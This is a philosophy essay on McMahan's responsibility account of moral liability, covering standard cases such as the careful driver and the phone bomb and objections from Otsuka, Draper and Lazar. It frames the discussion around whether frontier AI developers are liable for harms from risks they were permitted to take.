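# Are AI developers liable for risks they were permitted to take? The responsibility account of liability applied to frontier AI

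## What it means to be liable without being to blame

Moral liability is a concept from the ethics of self-defence and war. A person is liable to a harm if, because of what she has done, others would not wrong her by making her bear it when that is necessary to avert or repair a wrong. In the simplest case, an attacker is liable to the force his victim needs to stop him. Philosophers disagree about whether people who blamelessly create a danger can also be liable. Jeff McMahan (2005) argues in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* that they can. His best-known example is a careful driver whose car goes out of control. He calls his theory the responsibility account because it bases liability on moral responsibility for a threat and does not require fault.

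McMahan wrote mainly about killing, but he notes that liability extends to other harms and that much of his argument applies to them too. For companies that build advanced AI, the relevant harms are burdens such as payments and restrictions, which somebody has to bear if a risky technology does damage.

### Liability, desert and blame

A person can act wrongly without wronging anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights gives the example of a rich person who gives nothing to charity. She may act wrongly, but she wrongs no one because she owes the money to nobody in particular. Someone who breaks a promise, however, wrongs a particular person, who can ordinarily expect an apology and compensation. A person who is liable to a burden has no claim to either from those who impose it on her.

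A person can be liable without having done anything bad. Suppose you borrow a neighbour's ladder, set it on level ground and use it with care, and a rung snaps. Either you or your neighbour will have to pay for the damage. He plausibly does you no wrong by asking you to pay, since you chose to use the ladder for your own purposes and he only lent it. If so, you are liable for the cost.

You do not deserve it, however. Someone deserves a harm if there is a reason to inflict it on her for what she did, whether or not it prevents any other harm. A man who scratches a stranger's car out of spite may deserve to suffer for it even if an insurer has paid for the repair and he will never do it again. But if the ladder had held, nobody would have had any reason to take your money. McMahan explains in *Proportionate Defense* that giving people what they deserve can be an end in itself, whereas liability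 concerns the just distribution of harm when some harm is unavoidable.

Culpability is blameworthiness for an act, through bad intent, recklessness or negligence. A driver who reads messages at the wheel for a mile and hits nobody is culpable, but she has no damage to pay for. If her distraction endangers someone, she can be liable to far more harm than she deserves. McMahan holds that a driver momentarily distracted by her phone is liable to be killed if nothing else will stop her running over a pedestrian, but certainly does not deserve to die. A person can also be liable to less harm than he deserves. If a bystander can stop a would-be murderer by knocking him unconscious, the attacker is liable only to that, though he may deserve much worse.

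A court that fines the man who scratched the car decides how much punishment he deserves from what he did and his state of mind. Defence aims to prevent harm, so the amount of harm to which a person is liable can change with circumstances that have nothing to do with her. McMahan imagines a man charging at someone with a meat cleaver. The attacker is liable to be killed if the victim has only a flamethrower, but only to be shot in the leg if the victim also has a pistol and is a good shot. Liability also depends on other people's conduct. When two people share responsibility for a harm that one of them must suffer, McMahan would divide it in proportion to their responsibility if possible, and otherwise place it on the more responsible person.

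This leaves open whether a person must be culpable to be liable. Some theorists think so, and on their view neither the careful borrower nor the careful driver is liable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes this culpability account as one of the main rivals to McMahan's. The dispute is over the people *Defensive Liability Without Culpability* (Bazargan 2016) calls minimally responsible threateners, who bear some responsibility for an objectively wrongful threat but too little to count as culpable. Bazargan includes people who act under duress and people with certain cognitive impairments. The kind that matters most for a risky technology is the person who believes, with good reason but mistakenly, that a risky activity will not wrongfully harm anyone.

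Victor Tadros, in *Duty and Liability*, thinks that even McMahan ties liability too closely to what people have done. High earners are liable to a higher rate of income tax, and in some countries young adults may be liable to conscription, though neither group has forfeited anything by its conduct. On his view, a person is liable to bear a burden whenever others may enforce her duty to bear it, whatever the source of that duty. So even if a company bears no responsibility for some damage, a state may still be permitted to make it contribute to the repair, just as a state may tax people who have caused no damage. In what follows, though, liability is meant in McMahan's sense, so it depends on what the liable party did.

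### Permitted on the evidence, justified by the facts

People often act well on the information they have and still cause something terrible. The British moral philosopher Derek Parfit separated the judgements we might make about them, and The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* illustrates his distinction with a baby and a piece of candy. Someone leaves the baby with the candy, having no reason to suspect that it is poisoned. She did nothing wrong given everything she could reasonably know, but leaving the candy with the baby was wrong given all the facts. By contrast, a man who snatches the candy for his own amusement saves the baby's life but is still open to criticism for his selfishness.

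An act has an evidence-relative permission when it is permissible given what the agent could reasonably know. It has an objective justification when it is justified given all the facts, including how it will turn out. Philosophers dispute whether "wrong" has several senses or one sense that we apply to different bodies of information, and the essay in The Philosophers' Magazine finds difficulties with both answers. The two judgements about the poisoned candy differ either way.

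McMahan reserves "justification" for the objective kind. He illustrates why with a case in which a villain points a gun at you and begins to squeeze the trigger. You both reasonably believe the gun is loaded, but it is empty. If you knew that, killing him would plainly be unjustified, and McMahan doubts that your ignorance could justify it. He would say that you have an excuse, meaning that your act was unjustified but you are not to blame for it.

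In debates about risk, "permissible" almost always means permissible on the evidence. Calling it permissible to drive or to run a chemical plant means that the known dangers are small enough, or the expected benefits large enough, to make the activity reasonable. A particular journey may still turn out to have been unjustified by the facts. A faultless act can therefore lack objective justification, and often the agent cannot find this out until it is too late. McMahan's claim that people can be liable without blame concerns acts of this sort, so a company cannot answer it merely by showing that its decision was reasonable at the time. Showing that the decision was legal is an even weaker answer.

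### Unjust threats, and rights infringed or violated

An unjust threat is a threat of harm to someone who is neither liable to that harm nor has consented to it. A boxer threatens his opponent with harm, for example, but the threat is not unjust because the opponent has agreed to the fight. Whether a threat is unjust depends on the position of the person in danger, not on the character of whoever endangers her.

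McMahan has an example in which the two come apart. The identical twin of an escaped murderer has a breakdown on a stormy night. Unaware that his brother is thought to be hiding nearby, he knocks at the nearest house to ask for a telephone. The frightened resident takes him for the killer and lunges at him with a knife. She may be acting quite reasonably, with a full excuse, but her visitor has done nothing to lose his protection against being stabbed. She poses an unjust threat to him. (The definitions of liability and unjust threat lean on each other, but the circle does no damage in a case like this one, because it starts from a victim who has endangered nobody.)

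A second distinction concerns people who knowingly act against someone's right and have a good reason for it. A person who acts against a right with justification infringes it, while a person who does so without justification violates it. *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co* (Christie, 2006) traces the distinction to the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson and retells a case of Joel Feinberg's that is now a standard illustration. A backpacker caught in a blizzard in a remote area breaks into an empty cabin, stays for three days, eats the food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Feinberg holds that the backpacker was justified, and so only infringed the owner's rights, but that he must pay for what he used.

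Christie himself thinks that a person who destroys property to save a life owes no compensation, and that the law offers little support for the contrary view. His article concerns a 1910 case in which a ship's crew kept their vessel tied to a dock through a violent storm. The Supreme Court of Minnesota found that the master was right not to cast off, but still made the ship's owners pay $500 for the damage to the dock. Christie reads the decision narrowly, as one about people who deliberately sacrificed someone else's property to save their own.

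The dispute bears on McMahan's account because he holds that justification defeats liability. He describes a bomber pilot in a just war whose attack on a military target will kill some civilians in a neutral country as a side effect. If the attack is proportionate and objectively justified, the pilot infringes the civilians' rights without violating them. He does not become liable to be killed, because in McMahan's view nobody loses rights merely by acting with moral justification. This claim is compatible with Feinberg's, since McMahan's is about defensive killing and Feinberg's is about compensation owed afterwards. A person whose act was justified might keep her full right not to be attacked and still have to compensate the people her act harmed.

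### Why "liable" does not mean "may be harmed"

The pilot's case also shows that it is sometimes permissible to harm a person who is not liable. McMahan thinks that the civilians may shoot the pilot down, since nobody has to submit to being wronged just because the wrong is justified. Jonathan Quong (2013) argues in *Proportionality in Defensive Harm* that a person's liability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for it to be permissible, all things considered, to harm him. It is not necessary because a justified attack in a just war may kill bystanders who are not liable, and it is not sufficient because harming a liable person may have terrible consequences for third parties.

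Two further conditions limit what anyone may do to a liable person. Necessity rules out a defensive act if a less harmful one would avert the same threat as well. Proportionality rules out an act if, compared with doing nothing, its bad effects are excessive in relation to the harm it prevents. In Quong's example, a man who is about to break someone's finger has made himself liable to some defensive harm, but not to death, even if killing him is the only way to save the finger. Quong concludes that a person is always liable to a particular amount of harm.

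McMahan calls this limit on what a liable person may suffer narrow proportionality. Wide proportionality limits harm to people who are not liable to it. It is much stricter because these people keep their rights, which only a substantially greater good can override. Both limits can apply to the same person. If someone is liable to a certain amount of harm but only a larger amount will avert the threat, her liability can justify the harm up to that amount, and the rest needs a separate justification as the lesser evil.

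Theorists disagree about whether necessity is part of liability or a separate requirement. McMahan makes it part of liability, so a person cannot be liable to a harm that achieves nothing, while Quong treats it as separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests McMahan's view with a gunman who chases his victim to the edge of a cliff without knowing that the victim has a parachute. Both sides agree that the victim should not shoot the gunman. On McMahan's view, the gunman is not liable to be shot, which raises the awkward question of whether he may fight back if the victim shoots instead of jumping. On rival views, he is liable, but shooting him is wrong for some other reason.

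The same is true of financial costs. A firm could be liable for the damage its product caused, but it could still be wrong to collect the whole sum at once, because the firm would collapse and employees and customers who had no part in the decision would bear the loss.

### The question about AI developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Suppose such a company took a risk that its system would seriously harm people who never agreed to bear that risk, and that it was permitted to do so on the evidence it had. The system now threatens or causes that harm. Is the company liable for the cost of preventing or repairing it, even if it took every care and did nothing blameworthy?

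The answer depends on six further questions:

1. What is the test? McMahan asks for more than a causal link between a person and a harm, and the details decide whom the test catches.
2. Is the test defensible? Many critics think that a choice made with due care is too slight a thing to cost anyone her protection against harm.
3. Was the risk foreseeable? Some dangers of AI are familiar and others are conjectural, and it is unclear how definite a danger must be before a developer answers for it.
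4. Was the activity justified? An objective justification would defeat liability on McMahan's account, while a merely evidence-relative permission would not.
5. Does harm done by an AI system trace back to its maker? The system may have acted in a way that nobody at the company chose or predicted.
6. What would the maker be liable to? Even a sound argument for liability leaves open how large the cost may be and what form it may take.

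## The careful driver and the test McMahan draws from her case

McMahan reaches his test for liability by comparing people who endanger someone through no fault of their own. He thinks the careful driver is liable, and he explains why partly through two other cases, a householder who attacks a harmless visitor by mistake and a man whose phone call will set off a bomb.

### A car out of control

In the 2005 version of the case, the driver keeps her car in good repair and always drives cautiously and alertly. One day, freak circumstances send the car out of control and towards a pedestrian. The car will kill him unless he blows it up with an explosive device, which would also kill the driver. She meant no harm and was neither reckless nor negligent. McMahan attributes the threat entirely to bad luck, but he holds that the pedestrian would not wrong her by killing her.

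McMahan bases the driver's responsibility on her decision to drive, which she made before the emergency. She set a heavy car moving for her own purposes, knowing there was a tiny risk that she would lose control of it and endanger innocent people. She is therefore responsible even though she may be able to do nothing once the car has veered.

McMahan returned to the case in his book *Killing in War* (2009). Burri (2020), in *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*, retells it with the driver on her way to the cinema, and quotes a passage that specifies more precisely what she knows. She cannot foresee that she will harm anyone on this trip, but she knows that driving in general carries a very small risk of great harm, so small that driving, "considered as a type of activity, is entirely permissible".

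McMahan holds the driver liable because she exposed the pedestrian to a risk of serious harm, while the pedestrian imposed no comparable risk on her. He concedes that this difference has comparatively slight moral significance. He does not rely on the natural explanation that she could have stayed at home, since the pedestrian could have stayed at home too.

McMahan did not always think the driver was liable. In *Nonresponsible Killers*, McMahan (2018) recalls arguing in 1994 that it is normally impermissible to kill anyone who poses a threat innocently. He now restricts that claim to nonresponsible threats, people who endanger others without having chosen to do anything that foreseeably risked it. His example is child soldiers whose captors have abducted, brutalised and lied to them, and then drugged them to remove their inhibitions about killing. The driver was also blameless, but she chose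 freely and knew what kind of activity she was choosing.

### The mistaken resident

The resident who mistakes an escaped murderer's harmless twin for the killer and lunges at him with a knife may be as blameless as the driver. But she intends to harm him, while the driver intends no harm. McMahan counts both as liable. If he is right, liability does not require an intention to harm, and a reasonable belief that one is acting in self-defense does not rule it out.

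McMahan suggests that the resident may come closer than the driver to escaping liability, even though she is trying to stab someone. He expects most people to find this implausible. We can suppose that she has almost no chance of discovering, in the few seconds she has, that her visitor is harmless. But she knows that she is threatening somebody, and McMahan thinks this may make her responsible for ensuring that the threat is not unjust.

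### The man with the phone

In the last of the three cases, a villain has tied you to a bomb and secretly altered a stranger's cell phone so that pressing "send" will detonate the bomb. The stranger has entered a number and is about to press "send". You cannot escape or warn him, but the villain has given you a weapon you could use to kill the stranger.

The caller has much in common with the driver. He is a responsible adult, he acts freely, and he is about to kill someone who has done nothing to lose her protection against being killed. In earlier work, McMahan assumed that anyone who causes harm by a voluntary act is responsible for it to some degree, however good the excuse. The phone case convinced him that he was wrong. Using a phone does not typically endanger anyone, and the caller has no way of knowing that this call will. The caller is therefore not responsible for the threat and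 not liable to be killed.

McMahan places him in the same moral category as the man in Judith Jarvis Thomson's example whom a villain pushes off a cliff towards someone lying below. On McMahan's view, wronging someone requires moral responsibility, so neither man would wrong the person he killed, just as a falling boulder wouldn't. McMahan recognises that most people think it permissible to kill such threats in self-defence, but he disagrees.

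The comparison between the driver and the caller is meant to isolate the importance of foreseeable risk, but the phone case also contains a villain who planned the death, which might influence our judgement of the caller. Burri therefore replaces the phone case with another of Thomson's examples. A homeowner comes in at nine every evening and switches on the hall light. Tonight, through an extraordinary series of coincidences, the switch will cause a flash of lightning in a nearby house and kill the neighbour. If the homeowner also seems not to be liable, the villain's presence cannot be what makes the caller seem not to be liable.

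It is unclear how the driver's risk was foreseeable in a way that the homeowner's was not. Burri points out that both would rightly have been surprised to learn that they were about to endanger someone. Neither harm was foreseeable if the word means unsurprising, and both were if it means conceivable, since we can always imagine an ordinary act leading to a death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about the caller. Somebody could have rigged his phone, though this is much less likely than a car accident, so he and the driver seem to differ only in degree. Yet on McMahan's account the driver is liable to be killed and the caller is not.

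McMahan deals with the difficulty by looking at the type of activity. People know that driving sometimes kills bystanders, but they know of no such risk from phone calls. He also considers someone who has flu without symptoms and goes out in public, where they may infect a baby or a frail old person. People know this can happen, or ought to, so even going to the shops can impose a foreseeable risk. The test depends heavily on what people already know about an activity's dangers, so it is easier to apply to driving, with its long record of accidents, than to a new technology.

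### The conditions of liability

On McMahan's account, a person becomes liable to defensive killing when she is morally responsible for an unjust threat and the act that produced it was not objectively justified. Taken together with what he says about responsibility, this gives five conditions:

1. The person is a morally responsible agent.
2. She acted voluntarily.
3. Her act was of a type known, or able to be seen, to impose a risk of significant harm on others, or she ought to have foreseen in the circumstances that it carried a non-negligible risk of significant unjust harm.
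4. Her act gave rise to an unjust threat.
5. Her act lacked objective justification.

Responsible agency is not a demanding requirement. Lazar (2010), in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, summarises the version in *Killing in War* as some degree of physical and psychological self-control and the capacity for rational choice. The drugged child soldiers do not have enough of either. The man pushed off the cliff may have enough of both, but he does not meet the separate requirement of acting voluntarily, because he did not choose to fall.

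A person meets the condition about risk if either the type of activity is risky or she ought to have foreseen the danger of the particular act. The driver meets it because driving is a risky type of activity, even if nothing about her car or the road gave her cause for concern. Making phone calls is not a risky type of activity, but a caller who had received a credible warning about the bomb would still meet the condition, because he ought to have foreseen the danger of that particular call. McMahan does not say how probable a harm must be to count as foreseeable, only that the probability can be comparatively low, as it is with driving.

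*Killing in War* seems to require even less for responsibility. On Lazar's reading, a person escapes responsibility only if he could not have known that his action risked contributing to the threat, a condition Lazar calls weak and somewhat vague. But in a passage that Burri quotes, the book also requires some connection between the kind of act and the kind of threat. The connection is obvious when a car runs someone over. Suppose instead that a villain had wired the driver's ignition to a distant bomb. Driving is risky, but its known risks do not include setting off a bomb, so she would presumably be in the same position as the man with the phone.

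The requirement of an actual threat makes liability depend on luck. McMahan imagines that the car veers towards another careful driver instead of a pedestrian. Both drivers have made the same choice and imposed the same sort of risk. He expects most people to agree that the driver in danger may defend herself, and that the driver whose car has veered may not attack first to prevent this. If so, imposing a risk is not enough to make a person liable. She must also be causally responsible for a threat, so careful drivers who get home without incident are not liable.

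McMahan is less comfortable with requiring a threat for liability when people try to do harm and fail. In one of his examples, a villain in an alley is pulling the trigger of a gun you have secretly emptied, while a second villain prepares to shoot you through a narrow basement window. You can save yourself only by shooting the first man so that his body blocks the window. He poses no danger to you, but McMahan's intuition is that you may shoot him. McMahan admits that the example counts against his own account as much as against the view that liability requires culpability. But he cannot find a principled limit on liability if it doesn't require a threat. If a failed attempt is enough, it is hard to explain why an intention to kill, or a murder years ago, is not. He uses the two drivers to argue for keeping the requirement.

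The condition most likely to seem unfair to the driver is the lack of objective justification, since she acted reasonably. McMahan answers that nobody is justified in driving a car that will in fact go out of control. Her ignorance excuses her completely but does not justify the drive. If she had known what would happen, she could not permissibly have set out, since nobody may knowingly kill a pedestrian to see a film.

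An everyday trip that threatens an innocent person's life almost certainly meets this condition, because hardly any trip is important enough to justify a death. McMahan extends the verdict even to an ambulance driver on her way to an accident, but he exempts the bomber pilot in a just war, whose attack is justified despite the deaths it will cause. The caller's act is also objectively unjustified, and he is not liable only because he could not have foreseen the danger.

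McMahan says that most of us have only weak or doubtful intuitions about the driver, so we need a theory to guide us. He does not present her case as proof that his account is correct, and support for the account must therefore come mostly from the argument behind it. Finding the verdict on the driver hard to believe does not by itself mean that someone has overlooked anything.

### How liability comes in degrees

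On McMahan's account, a person's liability varies with how responsible she is for a threat. Lazar distinguishes two levels of responsibility. A person is minimally responsible if her voluntary choices foreseeably contributed to the threat. She is maximally responsible if it is also appropriate to blame or praise her for her contribution. The driver is only minimally responsible, unlike a murderer, who is culpable. This difference affects narrow proportionality, because the more responsible a person is, the more harm others may do to her.

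Lazar illustrates this with a man who is trying to take a precious vase. Its owner has four ways of stopping him:

- Bottle: she breaks a bottle over his head. This is certain to work and does her no harm.
- Tackle: she brings him down with a rugby tackle. This is also certain to work and hurts him less, but it leaves her bruised.
- Kick: she kicks him in the shins. This hurts him least and does not hurt her, but it is less likely to work.
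- Grab: she lunges for the vase, foreseeing that she will knock over a bottle beside it. The bottle will fall on his head with the same force as if she had hit him with it.

If the man is a culpable thief, she may use the bottle. If he is only minimally responsible, perhaps because he has good reason to think that the vase is his, she should choose the kick instead, even though she is then more likely to lose the vase. A defender may use only the force she needs, but this could mean the force that makes success certain or the force that will probably work. Narrow proportionality determines which she may use, because the more responsible the man is, the more she may do to make success certain.

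His degree of responsibility also affects how much harm she must accept herself. If he is only minimally responsible, she should choose the tackle over the bottle and accept the bruises, though she probably need not accept a very serious injury for his sake. She may also have to choose the grab over the bottle, even though the blow to his head would be just as hard, because McMahan regards intentional harm as morally more serious than harm that is merely foreseen. None of this gives her a reason to hurt a culpable thief for its own sake. If the kick were as sure to work as the bottle, she would have to use the kick instead, however wicked he was.

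The driver is at the bottom of the scale, so it may seem puzzling that she is liable to be killed. McMahan (2011), in *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War*, accepts that death is glaringly disproportionate to minimal responsibility, but argues that she is liable because liability is partly comparative. If one of two people must die, and the only relevant difference between them is that one is slightly responsible for this, her slight responsibility is enough to make her the one who should die. This argument is poor as an account of what she deserves, but more plausible as an account of who should suffer a harm that one of them cannot avoid.

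The answer changes when the two people can share the harm. McMahan supposes that a minimally responsible person will paralyse you unless you paralyse him. If those are the only possibilities, and nothing else distinguishes the two of you, he is liable to total paralysis. But if you could defend yourself in a way that left him the use of his arms and made you lose a finger, he may be liable only to paralysis below the arms, and you must accept the loss. A culpable attacker would still be liable to total paralysis.

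McMahan thinks the unfairness of an undivided burden may still matter afterwards. If you had no choice but to paralyse the minimally responsible person completely, you seem to have a reason to compensate him in part, so that the outcome comes closer to a fair division. McMahan also uses this unfairness to explain why numbers matter. You may kill a thousand culpable attackers, one after another, if each will otherwise kill you, but killing a thousand minimally responsible people for the same reason seems disproportionate. Each death would impose a burden that it would have been fairer to share, and enough of these deaths may outweigh your claim to survive.

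A financial cost is usually much easier to divide than a death or paralysis. The driver's case therefore gives little reason to think that a minimally responsible company would be liable for an entire loss when it could share the cost with others.

### The six factors of 2011

In the same paper, McMahan lists the factors that determine whether a person is liable and to how much:

1. the expected wrongful harm that will occur unless others harm her;
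2. the degree of her causal contribution to it;
3. whether the harm is foreseeable and, if so, whether she contributes to it intentionally, recklessly or negligently;
4. how far any excuses reduce her responsibility;
5. whether other people are more responsible, and by how much;
6. how far harming her can be expected to reduce the expected harm.

He does not assign weights to these factors. The careful driver does not contribute to the threat intentionally, recklessly or negligently, and she has a full excuse. But four factors count against her: she will kill an innocent person unless she is stopped, her car is the direct cause of the danger, nobody else is more responsible, and destroying the car will remove the danger entirely.

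McMahan defines expected harm as the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of killing fifty people is thus the same expected harm as the certainty of killing five. This allows a very large harm to count heavily even when it is unlikely. It also complicates the requirement of an actual threat. McMahan argues that soldiers who go armed into a war zone on the unjust side are liable because they significantly increase the risk of wrongful killing, even if they end up harming no one. The two careful drivers also impose risks on each other, but neither is liable until her car goes out of control. The difference may be that the soldiers are prepared to kill if the need arises, and there is a significant chance that it will, whereas the drivers have no such commitment and impose only a tiny risk.

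The final factor, how far harming the person would help, limits liability even for people who have behaved badly. For McMahan, a culpable supporter of an unjust war is not liable to be killed if her death would do nothing to reduce the threat. Similarly, a company's responsibility for a danger would not make it liable to a burden that did nothing to avert or repair the harm. Anyone imposing such a burden would have to defend it as punishment or on some other ground.

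### Reasonable mistakes and false appearances

The 2011 paper also withdraws a claim about people who attack by mistake. In *Killing in War*, McMahan had argued that someone who attacks a non-liable person without objective justification may become liable to counterattack, even if he reasonably believes his target is liable. This implied that a soldier fighting for a just cause makes himself liable when he attacks an enemy soldier who looks dangerous but poses no threat. McMahan now thinks this is false and that the account needs revision.

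McMahan gives the example of a practical joker who pretends to be about to murder a woman, so convincingly that she cannot tell the joke from a real attack. She has a weapon and is about to kill him in what she takes to be self-defence. A third party knows all the facts but can save the joker only by killing her. McMahan thinks the third party must not kill her. She and the joker both bear some responsibility for the situation in which one of them will die, but the joker bears much more, so other things being equal, the harm should fall on him.

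McMahan thinks that the harmless enemy soldier is in a similar position, because he chose to enter a war zone looking like someone committed to attacking his enemies. The revision applies only when the person attacked is responsible for appearing dangerous, so it does not help everyone who makes a reasonable mistake. The resident who attacks the murderer's twin remains liable on the revised account, because the twin only knocked at the door to ask for a telephone. The driver also remains liable, because the pedestrian did nothing to bring the car towards him.

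Lazar had already objected to basing liability on responsibility for a false appearance. The soldier who looks dangerous and the soldier who shoots at him both made voluntary choices that led to their encounter. In Lazar's view, those choices distinguish them only if one is culpable and the other is not. The joker's case does not settle the dispute, because he is plainly at fault for frightening someone into shooting. A harmless soldier who reasonably believes in his cause may not be at fault, and it is harder to say why he should suffer for the other man's mistake.

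## The argument from fairness, and where Otsuka stands

McMahan's verdict on the careful driver rests on the idea that it is fairer for her to bear the harm than for the pedestrian to bear it. Kai Draper and Michael Otsuka had already made similar arguments in the early 1990s about people who shoot in mistaken self-defence.

### The gun owner and the dignitary

Draper (1993), in *Fairness and Self-Defense*, imagines that he lives in a dangerous area and justifiably buys a handgun for protection. One day he reasonably but mistakenly takes his neighbour for a threat to his life and starts shooting at him. The neighbour can save himself only by shooting Draper, and Draper thinks the neighbour may do so. When he bought the gun, Draper knew that guns are dangerous and that he might one day threaten an innocent person with it, and he took this risk for his own security. Now that he has done so,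 it seems fair that he should bear the harm.

A year later, without knowing of Draper's article, Otsuka (1994) gave a similar argument in *Killing the innocent in self-defense*. In his example, you reach out to shake hands with a foreign dignitary at a reception, and somebody secretly projects a realistic hologram of a pistol onto your hand. The dignitary, who is used to threats on her life, justifiably believes that you are about to assassinate her and coolly draws a pistol to shoot you. She is of sound mind, controls her actions and knows what a pistol does. Otsuka concludes that she is morally responsible for the threat to you, though not to blame for it, and that you may kill her to save yourself.

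Otsuka thinks this is not unfair to her. Anyone who shoots at another person knows that she is doing something dangerous, and if her target turns out to be innocent, she loses her own protection against being killed. In his words, she "takes a gamble by placing this moral immunity on the line".

Draper gambles when he buys the gun, but the dignitary doesn't gamble until she draws hers. The timing matters because a gamble is something one can decline. Draper had time to think and could have decided not to own a gun. The dignitary has a few seconds, and as far as she can tell, she will die if she does nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the difficulty worse by changing the case in which a resident mistakes a murderer's twin for the murderer. In the new version, the murderer is a notorious child-killer, so on her evidence the resident must use force to save her own child.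 It is odd to say that she gambled if she only did what her evidence required.

Otsuka's 1994 argument applies only to risky activity that the agent could have avoided, and Burri finds Otsuka's later discussion of this requirement inconclusive. The careful driver is an easier case than the dignitary because she chose in advance, as Draper did, and nothing forced her to go to the cinema.

### Option luck and brute luck

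Otsuka's talk of gambling draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who asked which inequalities are unjust. In Dworkin's terms, someone has option luck when she gains or loses by accepting an isolated risk that she should have anticipated and might have declined. All other luck is brute luck. An investor whose shares rise has good option luck. Someone hit by an unpredictable meteorite has bad brute luck, even though moving would have saved her. She may have a claim to compensation that a gambler who loses everything at roulette lacks.

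In *Moral luck*, Otsuka (2009) applies the distinction to blame. Moral luck occurs when a person's blameworthiness depends on things she cannot control. Otsuka argues that fairness does not rule out moral luck that people have exposed themselves to through their own choices, but he rejects moral luck that is unchosen and unavoidable.

*The Moral Responsibility Account of Liability to Defensive Killing* (Otsuka 2013), a draft of a later book chapter, applies the distinction to McMahan's man with the phone. The caller could have refrained from pressing "send", but a diner struck by a meteorite could also have picked a different table. Both have bad brute luck. Some critics will object that every act is a gamble, since anything we do might kill someone through a sufficiently improbable chain of events. Otsuka accepts that every act carries some risk, but denies that this removes the difference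 between losing at roulette and sitting in the path of a meteorite, or between firing a bullet at someone and making a phone call.

The careful driver less obviously belongs with the roulette player. In the version Otsuka quotes, she loses control because of a freak event she could not have anticipated, which sounds rather like a meteorite strike. Otsuka could reply that the driver's case differs from the meteorite because she knew what sort of accident she was risking, and that a roulette player cannot anticipate where the ball will land either. This is a good reply, but it depends on describing the risk in general terms, as the risk that a car may hit someone, which every driver should anticipate. Hardly any driver should anticipate that a well-maintained car will go out of control on a quiet evening.

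Dworkin's distinction also takes no account of how sensible a gamble was. In *An Argument for All-Luck Egalitarianism*, Knight compares Stephanie and Fiona. Stephanie's choice had a far better expected outcome than Fiona's, and she is in difficulty only because of astonishingly bad luck. Anyone who thinks that justice corrects only brute luck must refuse compensation to both, which seems wrong. Careful driving resembles Stephanie's choice. If option luck were all that mattered, a careful driver would be no better placed than a drunk one. McMahan avoids this result by making liability depend on how responsible someone is, but the idea of a gamble isn't enough to explain why the careful driver is less responsible.

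### The lorry driver's regret

Otsuka looks for further support in an example from the British philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over and kills a child through no fault of his own. He will feel differently about the death from any spectator, even one sitting next to him in the cab. We feel sorry for him, but in doing so we assume he has a special relation to the death, and pointing out that he was not at fault does not remove that relation. Williams calls the driver's feeling agent-regret, and adds that the driver may want to make recompense, or at least do something that symbolises it.

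Otsuka thinks that anything like the lorry driver's degree of regret would be out of place in the man whose phone set off a bomb. His reason is that the driver, though blameless, realises he chose an activity with a known risk of killing people, while the caller made no such choice.

This is doubtful as a description of how people feel. Someone who learned that he had killed a stranger by making a phone call might well be haunted by it, and his friends might not find this unreasonable. If so, people feel agent-regret because their own act caused a death, whether or not they knew the act was risky. Agent-regret would show that blameless agents have a special relation to what they cause, but it could not explain why the driver is liable and the caller is not.

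A special relation may also call for much less than liability. The legal theorists H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that people bear "outcome responsibility" for the results of their voluntary actions, regardless of fault, because these results help to make them who they are. Burri points out that Honoré did not think this was enough by itself to make anyone liable to pay compensation. Honoré thought an apology would often be enough if the conduct was not socially undesirable. The lorry driver who visits the child's parents and offers them money may be acting well even if they have no right to it. Williams's example therefore gives some support to the idea that a blameless person has something to answer for, but little to the idea that others may kill her.

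### Why Otsuka would spare the falling man

Otsuka has a separate argument about people who are not responsible for the threats they pose. A tornado has picked up a man, knocked him unconscious and hurled him down a well towards you. He will crush you unless you vaporise him. Like McMahan, Otsuka thinks vaporising him would be wrong, and he argues for this view by starting with a case about a bystander and changing it in stages.

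A runaway trolley is heading for you. You can stop it with a grenade, but the explosion will kill an innocent person lying beside the track. Otsuka holds that you may not throw the grenade. If the same person were trapped inside the trolley instead, he does not see how moving them a few feet could make it permissible to kill them. And if you may not destroy a trolley with an innocent person inside it, Otsuka does not see how you could be permitted to vaporise an innocent person whose own body is about to hit you.

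McMahan has pointed out that some people will reject the starting point, because they may think you are permitted to cause the death beside the track as a side effect of stopping the trolley. In the 2013 draft, Otsuka therefore looks for a killing that is clearly wrong and also resembles vaporising the falling man. The killing cannot make use of the victim, because that seems worse than removing a danger. Pushing a walker off a narrow bridge to escape a murderer is also unsuitable, because the walker's death is then a step on the way to safety, whereas vaporising the falling man removes the threat immediately.

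Otsuka uses a case from Judith Jarvis Thomson. A subway train is coming towards you, and the only refuge is a small alcove that a man already occupies. You can force your way in, but you will crush him to death. Crushing him and reaching safety are the same event, just as vaporising the falling man and removing the threat are. It is plainly wrong to crush the man in the alcove. Otsuka sees no morally relevant difference between him and the falling man, and concludes that vaporising the falling man is wrong too.

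Quong thinks the cases differ because the man in the alcove has a claim to the space he occupies and you would be taking advantage of that space, whereas you make no use of the falling man's body or space. Otsuka replies that arriving first doesn't give anyone so strong a claim to a public place. If two shipwrecked swimmers see a life ring and one of them grabs it, the other can reasonably ask to toss a coin for it. The same would apply to the alcove if the two people could settle who gets it without either crushing the other. Crushing the man in the alcove is wrong because he has a right over his own body, and the falling man has the same right.

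Helen Frowe objects that killing a bystander always uses him, while killing an innocent threat only eliminates a danger. McMahan answers that this follows from her definition of a bystander, which excludes anyone whose presence blocks an escape route. Frowe agrees that it is normally wrong to kill such a person to save one life, even though killing him need not use him. Otsuka's argument can start from people who are in the way, whether or not we call them bystanders.

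The conclusion is still hard to accept. Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (4)*, a blog post on a later treatment by Otsuka, reports that he extends it to someone who tries to kill you because a drug in his drink has left him not responsible for his actions. The post calls this surprising and counterintuitive. A reader who is certain that you may vaporise the falling man could reverse the argument and infer that you may crush the man in the alcove. Few people would accept that inference. Most are more likely to suspect that the two cases differ in some way nobody has yet identified.

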